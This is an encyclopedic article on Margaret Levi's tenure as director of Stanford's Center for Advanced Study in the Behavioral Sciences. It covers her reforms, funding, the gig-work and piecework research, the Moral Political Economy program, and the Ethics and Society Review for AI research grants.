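# Margaret Levi at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and its work on technology and society

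## The Center in 2014 and what Levi was hired to change

Margaret Levi is an American political scientist who directed the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS, or the Center) at Stanford University from 2014 to 2022. The Center brings scholars of human behavior to California for a year of thinking and writing away from their own universities. Levi kept that program and added a second, in which groups worked on research projects over multiple years. Several of these projects dealt with technology and its effects on work, democracy and the economy.

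### A year on the hill

The Ford Foundation paid for the Center, which opened in 1954 on a hilltop above the Stanford campus. The only older institute for advanced study was the one in Princeton where Albert Einstein worked. The new one was to concentrate on the social sciences, or "behavioral sciences," a name then coming into fashion. Fellows still come for a single academic year. The Center expects them to arrive the day after Labor Day, stay until late May, eat lunch there three or four days a week, and attend the weekly seminars and other talks. The rest of their time is their own. The stipend supplements sabbatical pay, so a fellow's home university usually covers part of the cost. Anyone who returns for a second stay has to bring their own funding.

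By 2016 more than 2,500 people had held fellowships, and they had worked on more than 1,900 books at the Center, according to CASBS's promotional brochure *Research That Informs and Transforms* (2016). The books include Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Edward Said's *Orientalism*. The count is generous because it includes any book that a fellow conceived, began or finished there. The collection also holds Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which first appeared in German twenty years before the Center opened. The former fellows include 25 Nobel laureates, most of whom won the prize after their stay. CASBS offers this as evidence that it spots people at the right moment. That may well be so, but it doesn't show how much the fellowship year itself contributed, a problem that came up again when Levi sought funding.

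For half a century, the Center chose fellows by nomination and did not accept applications. Legal History Blog's *Center for Advanced Study, Stanford, changes selection process, inviting applications* (2007) pointed out that the Center therefore never heard of promising work its recommenders didn't know about. The Center began accepting applications with the class of 2008–09, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *CASBS Fellow Selection Process Changes*.

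In 2008, the Center merged with Stanford and became one of the university's independent research institutes. Stanford University (2008) recorded $29 million of contribution revenue from the merger, when its own endowment was $17.2 billion. The $29 million is an accounting entry and may not match the Center's endowment, but it gives some idea of how small the Center was compared with Stanford. Most of the Center's endowment still came from the original Ford grant.

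### A director from inside

Levi had been a political scientist at the University of Washington for forty years. In much of her research, she asks why people go along with institutions that demand sacrifices from them. *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) examined taxation, and *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) examined military service. Trust is a large part of her answer. People comply more readily when they think that the government keeps its side of the bargain and that their fellow citizens are doing their part. *In the Interest of Others* (2013), which she wrote with the political scientist John Ahlquist, extended the question to labor unions and other organizations that get their members to act for more than material gain. This work led to her interest in the "community of fate," a group of people who believe that they share a future. She gave an interview on the subject to the website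 Edge.org in November 2014, which CASBS's *News* noted.

She had also been a fellow at the Center in 1993–94, when she worked on the book about military service and, with a group that met there, on *Analytic Narratives*, which applies formal models of choice to historical cases. She joined the board in 2002 and chaired it from 2007 to 2009, and the merger happened while she was chair. She listed the opening of applications among the changes that began during her years on the board.

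The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn left Harvard to become the Center's director in January 2011, The Harvard Crimson reported. He then left to become founding dean of the Minerva Project, a new venture in higher education. Iris Litt, a former director, returned as director while the board searched for a successor. Levi had already turned the job down twice. She told Social Science Space, in *A Pioneering Behavioral Science Think Tank at the Crossroads* (2014), that she was about to refuse a third time if accepting meant keeping things as they were. She changed her mind when she was promised that she, the board and the wider community of scholars would "rebuild and reinvent CASBS."

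The chair of the Center's board, the legal scholar Paul Brest, wanted "a more proactive agenda," closer ties with Stanford and more research projects, according to Social Science Space's *New Director Named at Stanford's CASBS* (2013). Levi took office on March 31, 2014, as the Center's tenth director in sixty years.

### What she thought was wrong

Levi's main complaint was that the Center had become "this monastic, or hermetic, kind of place." The founders had hoped that clever people living side by side would give one another ideas. By her account, the Center came to be organized around protecting the individual scholar over the years.

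The old Center did produce collaboration, some of it Levi's own, but nobody planned it. *Analytic Narratives*, a group book she co-wrote, came out of the Center, and so, in part, did behavioral economics. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a fellow in 1977–78, recalled in the Center's brochure that the economist Richard Thaler found himself a visiting post down the hill to spend time with him and Amos Tversky, and that the three talked for hours on walks around the grounds. Levi made a similar point about interdisciplinarity in the 1950s and 1960s, when institutions put many disciplines in one place and "maybe something happened (and maybe it didn't)." By 2014 she wanted the word to mean joint work on a common problem, with natural scientists, engineers, doctors and artists taking part as well.

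Money was also a problem. Levi said foundations and donors saw little reason to pay for privileged academics to take a year off teaching to write, since writing was already part of their job. Rawls worked on *A Theory of Justice* at the Center, and Albert Hirschman on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, but it would be hard to show that either book would have gone unwritten elsewhere. Levi said she knew "for a fact" that *Analytic Narratives* would not have happened without the Center. This is one participant's word, but the reasoning is sound enough, because people from several universities who want to write a book together need somewhere to meet for months, while an author working alone can write in any quiet room. Group work was therefore easier to ask donors to fund, since the Center had a better claim to have made a difference.

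Housing was her most practical worry. The fellowship dated from a time when a man could tell his wife and children that they were moving to California for a year, and when a professor could afford a house in Palo Alto. The fellows in the first four years included two women. By 2014 housing in Silicon Valley had become extremely expensive. The Center had no residences of its own and paid a lower stipend, and it was losing people as a result.

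### The plan and the first three groups

Levi planned to fix this by shifting the balance from individual scholars toward teams who wanted to solve a question together. She wanted several major research projects running at the Center at any time, and she wanted to bring in physics, biology, design, engineering, business and the arts. Collaborations would last longer than a year, but residencies would mostly be shorter, from a couple of weeks to nine months, so that scholars wouldn't have to find a house and a school district for one year. She expected some of these efforts to fail, and had adopted the phrase "failing harder" to describe this.

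In the summer of 2014, the Center was planning three working groups. Levi regarded their subjects as more fundamental than policy questions.

The first was about intimacy in later life. Many couples divorce in their fifties with thirty or more years still to live, and Levi thought research on aging offered them little on how older people form and re-form relationships. Pepper Schwartz, a sociologist at the University of Washington, led the group. Another group took up the future of work and workers, and Levi, a scholar of labor, expected to play an active part. Its leaders were the Stanford sociologist Woody Powell, Richard Locke of Brown University and John Markoff, who wrote about technology for the *New York Times*. The last looked at the networks of influence that émigrés create. It grew out of two biographies Levi had read for pleasure, both of Jewish émigrés from wartime Europe: Annie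 Cohen-Solal's of the art dealer Leo Castelli and Jeremy Adelman's of Hirschman. Both biographers joined the team.

Only the group on work had much to do with technology, so the original plan did not yet reflect the Center's later interest in the subject. The list also reflected personal ties, since Schwartz came from Levi's university and the two biographers were her acquaintances. The Center had given up nominations for fellows because they favored people the recommenders already knew, yet its first projects began in much the same way. Levi later made the selection of projects more formal. By the fall of 2016, an academic advisory committee and a set of criteria governed it, as Levi (2016) wrote in *Director's Message, Fall 2016*. Of the three original groups, only the one on work appears among the research initiatives in that year's brochure.

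Group research had started before Levi arrived. In 2013–14 CASBS began to host scholars who were trying to make scientific findings more reliable, after well-known results in medicine and psychology had failed to replicate. The much larger Mindset Scholars Network also dates from 2013. A "growth mindset" is the belief that intellectual ability can develop rather than being fixed, and the network studied whether encouraging it in schools could improve students' results. According to Stanford News' *Research center at Stanford uses social science inquiry to tackle solutions*, the network grew to 28 scholars from 16 universities. They ran the National Study of Learning Mindsets, the largest randomized trial of such interventions up to then, which tested measures such as short online exercises. CASBS listed the network as one of two organized groups using the Center as their research base in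 2015–16, and one fellowship that year carried its name. The network was the kind of project Levi had in mind, with a team, a question and an outside audience, but its subject was not technology.

### Objections

Levi said the rebuilding met "some resistance," mostly from former fellows and none from Stanford, the board or potential funders. She didn't name the objectors or give their reasons, but praise for the Center that CASBS printed in its brochure suggests what they stood to lose. The sociologist Michèle Lamont, a fellow in 2002–03, called the combination of forty first-rate minds from different disciplines "simply an unbeatable stimulus." Carol Heimer, a sociologist who came in 2015–16, admired the Center for protecting deep reflection while reminding scholars of pressing social problems, and thought it very important to get that balance right. Lamont valued having a full class of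 fellows together for a year, which visitors who stay for three weeks cannot provide.

The Center kept the single-year residential fellowship. The 2016 brochure describes it as the cornerstone of the Center and the projects as a "second pillar." In *Director's Message, Summer 2017*, Levi (2017) presented the new model as a combination of the traditional year and research programs lasting several years.

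Another worry was that outside funders would end up choosing the fellows. Levi answered that the Center kept the final say over every appointment and would give up the funding rather than take someone below its standard. This policy protects the quality of the fellows more than the range of subjects, since she granted in the same message that funders sometimes defined the area of work they would support.

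### Money and numbers

The new model brought in support. In July 2015 the Hewlett Foundation gave the Center $500,000 over two years to widen its range of problems and collaborations (*Stanford University*, 2015). The same year Sara Miller McCune, the founder of SAGE Publishing, endowed the directorship, according to *Organizational Behavior Scholar Sarah Soule Named Next CASBS Director* (2023) on Social Science Space, which SAGE runs. CASBS's *Levi Elected to National Academy of Sciences* (2015) was already using the title Sara Miller McCune Director by that spring. The directorship is the only Center post in Stanford University's *Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences*, a list of endowed positions. A gift of this kind funds the director's position but does not directly fund the fellows' stipends.

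In the fall of 2016 Levi wrote that the endowment still could not support a full class of forty, even at stipends she considered too low. The Center had 38 fellows that year, and outside sources paid for nine and a half of the places. The Berggruen Institute paid for five, having agreed to fund five fellows a year for five years. Its program at the Center was about Eastern and Western philosophical traditions. A Hewlett grant covered two places, Stanford's Cyber Initiative and a private donor paid for one each, and the Raikes Foundation and the Mindset Scholars Network together paid for the remaining half.

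Levi (2018) recalled in *Director's Message, Winter 2018* that the Center had fewer than thirty fellows when she arrived, even counting former fellows who had returned without a subsidy. By early 2018 it had about forty, nearly all of them new, and more than a third belonged to one of the projects, up from roughly a quarter in 2016. Lamont's remark suggests that a class of forty was already normal in 2002–03, so the rise in the total looks like a recovery, and the share tied to projects is the better measure of what Levi changed. She also reported that funding for basic costs was now stable. Levi (2019) added in *Director's Message, Spring 2019* that outside grants covered the projects in full and helped pay the program directors' salaries. These are Levi's own figures, from letters to the Center's friends and supporters, though they fit her 2014 argument that donors would pay for groups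 but not for sabbaticals.

The buildings were slower to change. The architect had designed the Center around private studies. In 2016 Levi described four fellows looking for somewhere to discuss a possible project. Other groups had taken both meeting rooms, there was yoga in the lounge, and the dining room was too loud. In good weather they could go outside, if they could find the movable whiteboard, a power outlet and a decent internet signal. By 2019 she was planning a new building for group work, which she called a "collaboratory."

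## Projects on work and the economy

The group on work that Levi planned in 2014 became the Future of Work and Workers project, which she led until 2018 with funding from the Rockefeller Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Stanford Cyber Initiative, according to CASBS's *The Future of Work and Workers (2014-18)*. Her collaborators included Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who designs systems for organizing online work, and Melissa Valentine, who teaches management science and engineering. The forecaster Paul Saffo and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, also took part. Levi told Stanford News that she wanted to know how workers could have voice and power "in an environment where unions have basically disappeared."

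### A hundred columns

The project began with a series of columns in the magazine *Pacific Standard*. A new one ran every weekday for several months from August 3, 2015, and nearly 100 appeared in all. The Center asked every contributor what worried or excited them most about the future of work, and the series didn't try to settle which opinions were right. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work and Workers* (2015) lists the replies. Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, wrote about independence and flexibility, while the researcher Alex Rosenblat wrote that for Uber drivers "data is the boss." Other contributors included Richard Trumka, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation; the economist Robert Solow; and a union organizer from Honduras.

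In her column *The Future of Work*, Levi argued that jobs were becoming casual again, as they had been on the docks in the 1920s and 1930s, when men who wanted a day's work waited by the shore while a hiring boss picked his favorites and turned away union organizers. Those dockers later formed strong unions, so insecure work doesn't rule out organizing. But they worked side by side, whereas many Uber drivers and online workers never meet. Levi suggested class-action lawsuits, laws that give contractors the rights of employees, and "digital hiring halls," where employers would have to go to find workers and the workers would control the supply of labor. None of these would replace the strike, which she considered the real source of workers' power. Before people could strike, they had to see themselves as a group with a shared future, and she wrote that creating such a community of fate "might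 be the hardest problem of all."

The series brought visitors to the Center, including a group of German parliamentarians, an organization of Danish business leaders and Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado. Stanford's account of these visits doesn't mention any resulting law or company policy.

### What piecework showed

The project's most substantial research was a 2017 paper by lead author Ali Alkhatib, then a doctoral student in computer science, with Bernstein and Levi. *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* argued that on-demand work is a modern form of piecework, which pays people for what they produce instead of for their time. On-demand work includes crowd work, such as labeling data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and gig work, such as driving for Uber. Researchers had called it piecework before, but only in passing. If the comparison holds, more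 than a century of evidence about piecework is relevant to how the platforms will develop.

Piecework spread through farms, textiles and railroads in the nineteenth century and peaked in the first half of the twentieth. Its share among metalworkers rose from 11% in 1938 to 60% in 1942, and a separate study put it at 8% in 1961. The paper's explanations for the collapse include better ways of rewarding teams, the move of manufacturing abroad, and the difficulty of judging work with many dimensions.

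The paper uses this history to examine how complex on-demand work could become. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer George Airy needed tables that would let sailors find their position from the stars. He split the calculations into steps simple enough for teenagers with basic algebra to do by mail, had two of them do each step, and paid another person to compare the answers. Piecework was limited to tasks that managers could measure and price. The Santa Fe Railway's efficiency experts could set a standard time for thousands of repair and engineering operations, but nobody could do that for scientific research. Piece rates also encourage people to produce more work of lower quality when quality is harder to measure than quantity.

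Computers have loosened some of these limits. London taxi drivers train for years to memorize the city's streets, while an Uber driver can follow a map on a phone. Software can also coordinate more elaborate processes than Airy or Henry Ford could. But it hasn't made the quality of work much easier to judge, since ratings on the platforms are inflated and a logo's quality depends partly on the client's taste. Alkhatib and colleagues therefore expected on-demand work to spread to many more occupations without becoming much more complex than piecework had been. They treated software as the worker's assistant or manager and hardly considered it a competitor. Levi's 2015 column described Mechanical Turk as offering work "a computer still can't do," and much less work fits that description now.

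Alkhatib and colleagues also examined how finely work can be divided. Employers first broke expert tasks into pieces for amateurs, as Airy did, and later divided the work of experts such as railway engineers. Managers who followed the engineer Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" timed the pieces with stopwatches and tried to speed them up. During the Second World War, factories trained women in one narrow part of a skilled job, and some of the women went on to develop wider expertise. The researchers thought that on-demand work had already repeated all of these steps except the narrow training, which they expected next, perhaps through online courses that qualify people for one kind of task.

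The comparison is weakest here, because the difficulty of measuring work once limited how finely it could be divided, and measurement is now trivial. A platform can record every click and keystroke, and its designers can rearrange the "assembly line" with a few lines of code. The limit is now how well workers can understand a small piece of a larger job. People who each edit one paragraph of a text make inconsistent changes, and a task is too small once understanding it takes longer than doing it. Piece rates don't pay for time spent switching between tasks or looking for the next one, so workers bear much of the cost of dividing the work.

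The authors also asked what this would mean for workers. Early observers thought piecework suited everyone, since workers could set their own pace and earned more when they produced more. Relations worsened as managers pushed for more output and workers slowed down to mislead the efficiency experts. In 1888 the "match-girls" of London, who made matches with poisonous white phosphorus, went on strike after their employer docked a worker's pay. They won, and collective action became a normal part of bargaining over piecework.

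Alkhatib and colleagues predicted that online workers would share pieceworkers' frustration but would struggle to organize until they had platforms for it. Strikers could once persuade others to join them at the factory gate, but a website has no equivalent place to do this. Algorithms, unlike foremen, also can't use discretion when a worker has a good excuse. The researchers suggested letting workers collectively reject a task and bringing back human supervisors. They also warned that historians know little about how pieceworkers got on with one another, apart from the match-girls. The match-girls worked together in a factory, so crowd workers seem more like Airy's human computers, who worked by mail, had little contact with one another and lost their jobs at 23. The paper records no strike among these computers.

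Later research supports part of this. Fairwork (2025), a project that rates platforms on their treatment of workers, reports that AI tools for hiring, scheduling, pay and surveillance are central to the American on-demand service industry. But workers may do better than the history suggests. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied short-term remote work, where job seekers far outnumber jobs, and found that workers still captured a substantial share of the gains. Applicants don't compete purely on price because workers differ and employers find searching difficult. Stanton and Thomas also estimated that traditional employment rules would reduce hiring and leave workers worse off overall. Their result weakens the assumption that people without a union must be getting a bad deal, although it covers only money and not whether workers have any say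 over how a platform treats them.

### The platform that was to follow

Levi and Bernstein also wanted to build their own version of the digital hiring hall. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers plan for digital companies and workers' rights* described a site that would verify people's courses, certificates and past jobs. Employers who can't check quality pay little, and poorly paid workers put in little effort, so both pay and quality fall. Verified skills might break this cycle, and workers could also use the site to band together over wages and conditions.

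A related, more ambitious plan is described in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Collective Action and Governance in an Online Piecework Economy*. The researchers would do fieldwork with people in data entry, domestic services and driving, then "design and launch" a platform that gig workers would govern together. The only publication the center lists for the project is the 2017 paper, which draws on existing scholarship, not the planned fieldwork. The platform does not appear to have launched.

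Bernstein did work on a similar crowdsourcing marketplace, Daemo, with a large online group of volunteers and researchers. Whiting, Gamage and colleagues wrote rules for it in *Designing A Constitution for a Self-Governing Crowdsourcing Marketplace*, and The Nation's *Can Worker Co-ops Make the Tech Sector More Equitable?* called it a pilot program. Daemo's developers started in 2015, before the piecework paper, so it didn't result from Levi's plan. Bernstein came to stress the limits of such tools. According to *Stanford professors help guide policymakers in shaping the future of work*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, he saw a problem for workers that code couldn't solve.

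### A new moral political economy

In 2018 Levi took up the wider economic system in a program called Creating a New Moral Political Economy. Its aim was to find an alternative to both Keynesianism, in which governments manage demand to keep people in work, and neoliberalism, the preference for free markets and small government that gained ground under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. The first funders were the Hewlett Foundation, the Berggruen Institute and the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta (CASBS, 2018). Hewlett and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, became the main supporters, and the Ford Foundation and an anonymous donor also contributed.

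Levi led the program with Zachary Ugolnik. It grew to include more than 100 academics, journalists, officials, technologists and members of civil society, according to CASBS's *Moral Political Economy*. Working groups covered subjects such as caregiving, decent jobs, supply chains, racial justice, the conduct of firms, and technology. Levi wrote the program's short book, published in 2021, with Federica Carugati, a specialist in the democratic institutions of ancient Greece and a former program director at the Center. Levi and Farrell (2023) edited *Creating a New Moral Political Economy*, the Winter 2023 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The issue has eleven lead essays, each with two responses. Six contributors to the *Pacific Standard* series also wrote for it, so the earlier project at least helped supply a network.

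In *Mobilizing in the Interest of Others*, Levi and Ugolnik (2023) set out the argument in four steps. First, economic frameworks have changed many times, so the present one is neither natural nor permanent. Second, economists should give up *homo economicus*, the model of a person who weighs only private costs and benefits, because people are social and gain from cooperation. Third, society should choose different goals and measure its success by whether people flourish and treat one another as equals, whereas GDP does not measure how unequally they live. Fourth, society should redesign its institutions to serve those goals and to help people see that their futures are connected.

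The steps need different kinds of support. History can show that change is possible, and research on behavior can show that people often cooperate, but neither can determine what a society should value. Most of the difficulty is in the last step, because small groups routinely cooperate, while the program's goal is cooperation across whole countries.

### Dockworkers and strangers

Levi proposes an "expanded" community of fate, one that includes strangers. Its members don't have to like one another, but they will make sacrifices for people who can never repay them.

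The evidence comes from the dockworkers' unions on the American West Coast and in Australia that Levi had studied with John Ahlquist. These unions mobilized their members on behalf of distant strangers. They first delivered the better pay, safer work, job security and insurance that members expect from a union. Their rules made leaders highly accountable. They also taught members about history and current events and let them debate whether to act and what to do. On this account, members could look beyond their own interests because they felt secure, trusted their leaders and had a regular way of deciding together, not because the unions recruited unusually generous people.

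The dockworkers are a good example because they made real sacrifices, but their example is hard to match. They had a union that got results, and they met one another at work. The piecework paper found that online workers mostly have neither an effective union nor a shared workplace.

The economists Samuel Bowles and Wendy Carlin responded favorably to the idea in *Foundations of an Expanded Community of Fate* (2023). They agreed that good rules aren't enough unless citizens care about others, and that institutions shape how much people care. They cited a study of Brazilian fishermen that compared ocean crews, who have to cooperate, with lake fishers, who work alone and compete. Generosity and fairness seem to grow where people depend on one another for a living. Policies that ignore such motives can backfire. For example, some evidence suggests that paying for blood reduces donations, at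 least among men.

Bowles and Carlin proposed mapping policies on a triangle, with government, markets and civil society at the corners, instead of on the usual line between state and market. They conceded that their model "does not show how an expanded community of fate might be created." The dockworkers show how one union created such a community, but a country can't govern itself the way a union local does.

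A more troubling objection is that people often feel solidarity with one group because they are against another. Carugati and Levi acknowledged in *A Moral Political Economy* that the Nazis used the German word for "community of fate," *Schicksalsgemeinschaft*, to mean a racist national community. Barack Obama and his speechwriter dropped the phrase from a speech when they learned this. Levi and Ugolnik added that Nazism and apartheid both united people across classes through contempt for the people they excluded.

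They respond by insisting that the community be "expanded and inclusive" and by looking for causes that don't need a human enemy. The world wars united people against other countries, whereas pandemics, climate disasters and economic insecurity threaten everyone. They also recommend shared public spaces, common rituals and institutions that meet people's material needs. They acknowledge that shared spaces only help if people are willing to share them. When the law required American towns to open their swimming pools to Black residents, some white officials filled the pools with concrete.

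The word "inclusive" describes the community they want but doesn't explain how to keep it that way. The dockworkers' example suggests a better reply, because their unions had a clear boundary between members and outsiders and still acted for outsiders. A group can therefore help strangers without admitting everyone, provided its members don't see outsiders as a threat. That is hard where many people believe that another group's gain must be their loss. Levi and Ugolnik considered this belief difficult, but not impossible, to change.

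### Algorithms and a common fate

*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade 2023), the program's main statement on technology, explains why software might make this harder. It treats algorithms as a new way of sorting people into categories. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Marion Fourcade, a sociologist, built on James Scott's account of how modern states simplified society so that officials could understand it. For example, states required surnames so that they could tax individuals. Bureaucratic categories were crude, but people usually knew which one they were in and could object to it or organize around it.

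Machine learning replaces these with narrow categories that change constantly and that people often can't see. An algorithm assigns someone to a group, tracks how they respond and reassigns them, without their knowledge. Companies still decide what the algorithm maximizes, such as time spent on a site, so they remain in charge even though users may feel they are simply getting what they want.

Credit is the clearest example. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used sex, race and neighborhood, and anyone could see the discrimination on a map of where banks refused to lend. After the government banned this, lenders turned to individual scores. Later systems used even weaker signals, such as a phone's average battery level. The results can still differ by race, but people who are turned down have no obvious group to join. Farrell and Fourcade concluded that these systems, by creating categories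 that nobody can understand, have "made it harder for people to identify their common fate."

The argument fits well with what Levi had seen in gig work, though it is a theory with examples and doesn't measure whether people organize less as a result. The economist and investor William Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, thought it underestimated resistance. He pointed to revived antitrust enforcement and to regulators who were examining whether gig workers are employees, and wondered whether society was starting to push back. He wasn't sure, adding that it would be "pretty to think so." He also wanted more about gig work, which the Center had studied for four years but the essay barely discussed. Outside the program, the economist J. Bradford DeLong discussed the essay in a Jordan Times column, *The algorithm society and its discontents*.

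### Ideas, policies and effects

In *À quoi doit ressembler le monde d'après ?*, a review of the 2021 book for a French magazine, the sociologist Frédéric Vandenberghe (2021) welcomed its attention to power and its attempt to reconnect economics with politics and ethics. But he thought its faith in behavioral science came close to benevolent technocracy, and noted that it overlooked feminist writing on care. He also thought it addressed American elites and stopped short of questioning capitalism. That last point is accurate, but Levi and her co-authors only set out to revise capitalist democracy. The psychologist Alison Gopnik later wrote a lead essay on care for the *Daedalus* issue.

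The book's concrete proposals include assemblies of citizens, chosen by lot, that would allocate public budgets, draft constitutions or regulate algorithms. But Carugati and Levi mostly left policy to others, writing, "We are neither political leaders nor policymakers." Levi and Ugolnik described the *Daedalus* issue as focused "less on policy per se than on ways to think about a problem," though it did include specific ideas such as "baby bonds," small public investments made now that would give children a return later in life.

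This division of labor fits poorly with Carugati and Levi's own theory of change. They argued that a crisis creates an opening, and that reformers need to have their ideas ready. Their models were Frances Perkins, who had designs for social insurance when the Great Depression brought Franklin Roosevelt to power, and the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who had proposals for school vouchers and a negative income tax. Both offered a moral vision together with measures that a government could adopt, while the program was much stronger on vision than on measures.

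According to CASBS, this work produced an online collection of more than a hundred syllabi, a website of members' proposals, a web series that began in 2020 and, from 2022, a project to attract a wider range of students to economics. The Falling Walls Foundation in Berlin named Levi's concept of a community of fate its social science and humanities breakthrough of 2020. The syllabi and the prize show that other people took an interest, but not that students learned a different economics or that any government changed its policies.

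The strongest evidence of the program's political influence comes from the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025. Levi and Ugolnik reported that the administration had "absorbed" three participants, Heather Boushey, Jennifer Harris and Joseph Kennedy III, and was seeking advice from the economist Darrick Hamilton. They wrote that it had tried to carry out some of the participants' proposals, but didn't say which ones or what came of them. It is also unclear whether the program changed these people's minds, since it may have invited them because they already agreed. Levi and Ugolnik conceded that the new thinking was "not yet widely adopted" and that the social movement it needed had not fully formed.

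## Artificial intelligence: public statements, fellows and ethics review

By the 2017–18 academic year, the Center had grouped several projects under the name Technology and Society. They looked at how social science could help with the problems that automation and AI create, but had little in common beyond that theme. Levi ran them as part of a wider effort to involve people from across Stanford, industry and government. The Center's most lasting work on AI, an ethics review for research proposals, began in 2020.

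### The fellows of 2017–18

The Berggruen Institute's program at the Center began with Eastern and Western philosophy, but in 2017–18 the institute supported three fellows to think about technology. John Markoff, a journalist, had helped lead Levi's original group on work. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer, had directed DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Tenzin Priyadarshi, a philosopher and Buddhist monk, ran the Ethics Initiative at the MIT Media Lab. On November 14, 2017, they appeared together at "AI, Automation and Society," the first in a series of public symposia. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI, Automation and Society* (2017), they were to discuss how quickly people were adopting AI, the ethical duties of scientists and companies, and what would happen to jobs.

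Markoff and Prabhakar previewed their views in *Journalist, ex-DARPA head, CASBS director talk artificial intelligence* (2017), an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily. Markoff hoped that talking robots could one day keep lonely old people company. He predicted that criminals would imitate a mother's voice to get a bank password, and worried that a hacker could cause large-scale destruction by breaking into a network of self-driving cars. Prabhakar disliked hearing people talk about machines as a "them." She called this "almost an excuse for not dealing with the humans" who design and use the machines. Both thought that consumers should be able to find out how an algorithm makes decisions for them.

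A journalist, an engineer and a monk were an unusual choice for a social science center, but they fit Levi's view of how to study technology. She told Stanford News that solving social problems "requires collaborative projects that bring together all the different perspectives." That argument applies to almost any subject, but she made a more specific case for involving social scientists in AI when she helped design the ethics review.

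Another project studied "digital natives," people born after the mid-1990s, and how they communicate. It led to the book *Gen Z, Explained* (2021), by Roberta Katz, a senior research scholar at the Center, and three co-authors. Each year, one fellow at the Center assessed how technology could improve the human experience of medicine. One of the Center's partners was Presence, a center at Stanford's medical school. Levi spoke at a Presence event on human and artificial intelligence in April 2018, according to *Digital Content*, a list of her talks and essays.

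### The elevator operator

The Stanford Daily also asked Levi whether robots would take people's jobs. She said that nobody could know yet, but that it was unlikely. By her account, only one job, elevator operator, had truly disappeared in the past half century. Even if machines took over some professions, she said, new roles would probably replace them, as happened when the car reduced the need for blacksmiths. She also thought society might need robots for difficult or dangerous work that people don't want to do.

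The newspaper gave no source for the claim about elevator operators, but it closely matches a finding by the economist James Bessen. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), he found that automation had eliminated only one of the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. Bessen was counting occupations that had vanished altogether, which is a weak test of whether technology puts people out of work. Blacksmiths, Levi's own example, still exist, so their trade counts as a survivor even though most of its jobs are gone.

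The distinction matters for AI because employers can stop hiring beginners long before an occupation disappears. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not be the whole explanation. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in 2026 that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Levi's prediction about mass job loss has therefore held so far, but counting the occupations that have disappeared would miss any harm to people at the start of their careers.

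Levi was more worried about power. She, Markoff and Prabhakar were all uneasy about technology companies that know far more than the public does. Levi had earlier raised a similar concern about gig workers, who also deal with a company that holds most of the information. In April 2018 she, Henry Farrell and the publisher Tim O'Reilly published "Mark Zuckerberg runs a nation-state, and he's the king" in Vox. Her later writing on the ethics review dealt mainly with bias, misuse and harm to minority groups, and did not return to the 2017 forecast about jobs.

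### What existing ethics boards leave out

American universities already review research through Institutional Review Boards (IRBs), committees that protect the people who take part in a study. The system grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and it does not cover harm to people outside the study. Under the federal regulations, known as the Common Rule, IRBs are to leave aside the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes this line to explain the gap. Much AI research has no human subjects, so many IRBs never examine it.

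David Magnus, a Stanford bioethicist, described a team that was developing wearable robotic devices. The team had thought through every relevant risk to the people who would test the devices, but had not considered the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore them in everyday life.

The remedy, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), began with an email about a rejected grant application, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. In the email, Debra Satz, a philosopher and Stanford dean, remarked that IRBs were concerned with risks to human subjects and not to human society. Michael Bernstein, Levi's co-author on the piecework paper, turned this remark into a plan to connect ethics review with grant money. He took it to Levi, who had been pursuing similar goals in the social sciences. They pitched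 it to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which funds AI research across the university and put them in touch with Magnus. The ESR started in 2020, and the Center coordinated and evaluated it.

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explained in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* why they tied ethics review to funding. Checklists and drop-in advice reach only people who already care about ethics. Some conferences require an ethics statement with each paper, but by then researchers have chosen their data and methods. Most AI researchers need money at the start, when they can still change the project.

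### From statement to funding

Applicants write a statement of about a page on the harm their project could do to society, groups within it and the rest of the world. For each risk, they give a principle that researchers in their field should follow and say how they will apply it in their project. For example, a team whose sensors could help an employer spy on its staff might adopt the principle that people should control data about themselves, and promise to keep the data on the user's device. The instructions in Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement* ask researchers to imagine that a company outside their control is selling the result.

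Applicants must propose a remedy for each risk, a requirement added after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. In the first year, 14 of 35 statements on the smaller grants discussed matters that an IRB handles, and the instructions now exclude these.

HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends a faculty panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, one who knows the general field and one from a different field, so a philosopher might read a proposal alongside an engineer. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score the applicants never see. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It clears some projects at once and asks other teams to reply, usually by explaining a safeguard or committing to a new one. This exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel then sends HAI its recommendation, and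 HAI releases the money. If the two sides can't agree, HAI's leadership decides.

Levi called this "more of a collaborative than a compliance model," and said decisions were ultimately up to the individual researcher. Her description fits the conversation, but applicants have it with people who can delay their funding. Bernstein and colleagues admitted that panelists tended to act as reviewers when they were supposed to be coaches. One engineer found the final round of replies "a little bit like busy work."

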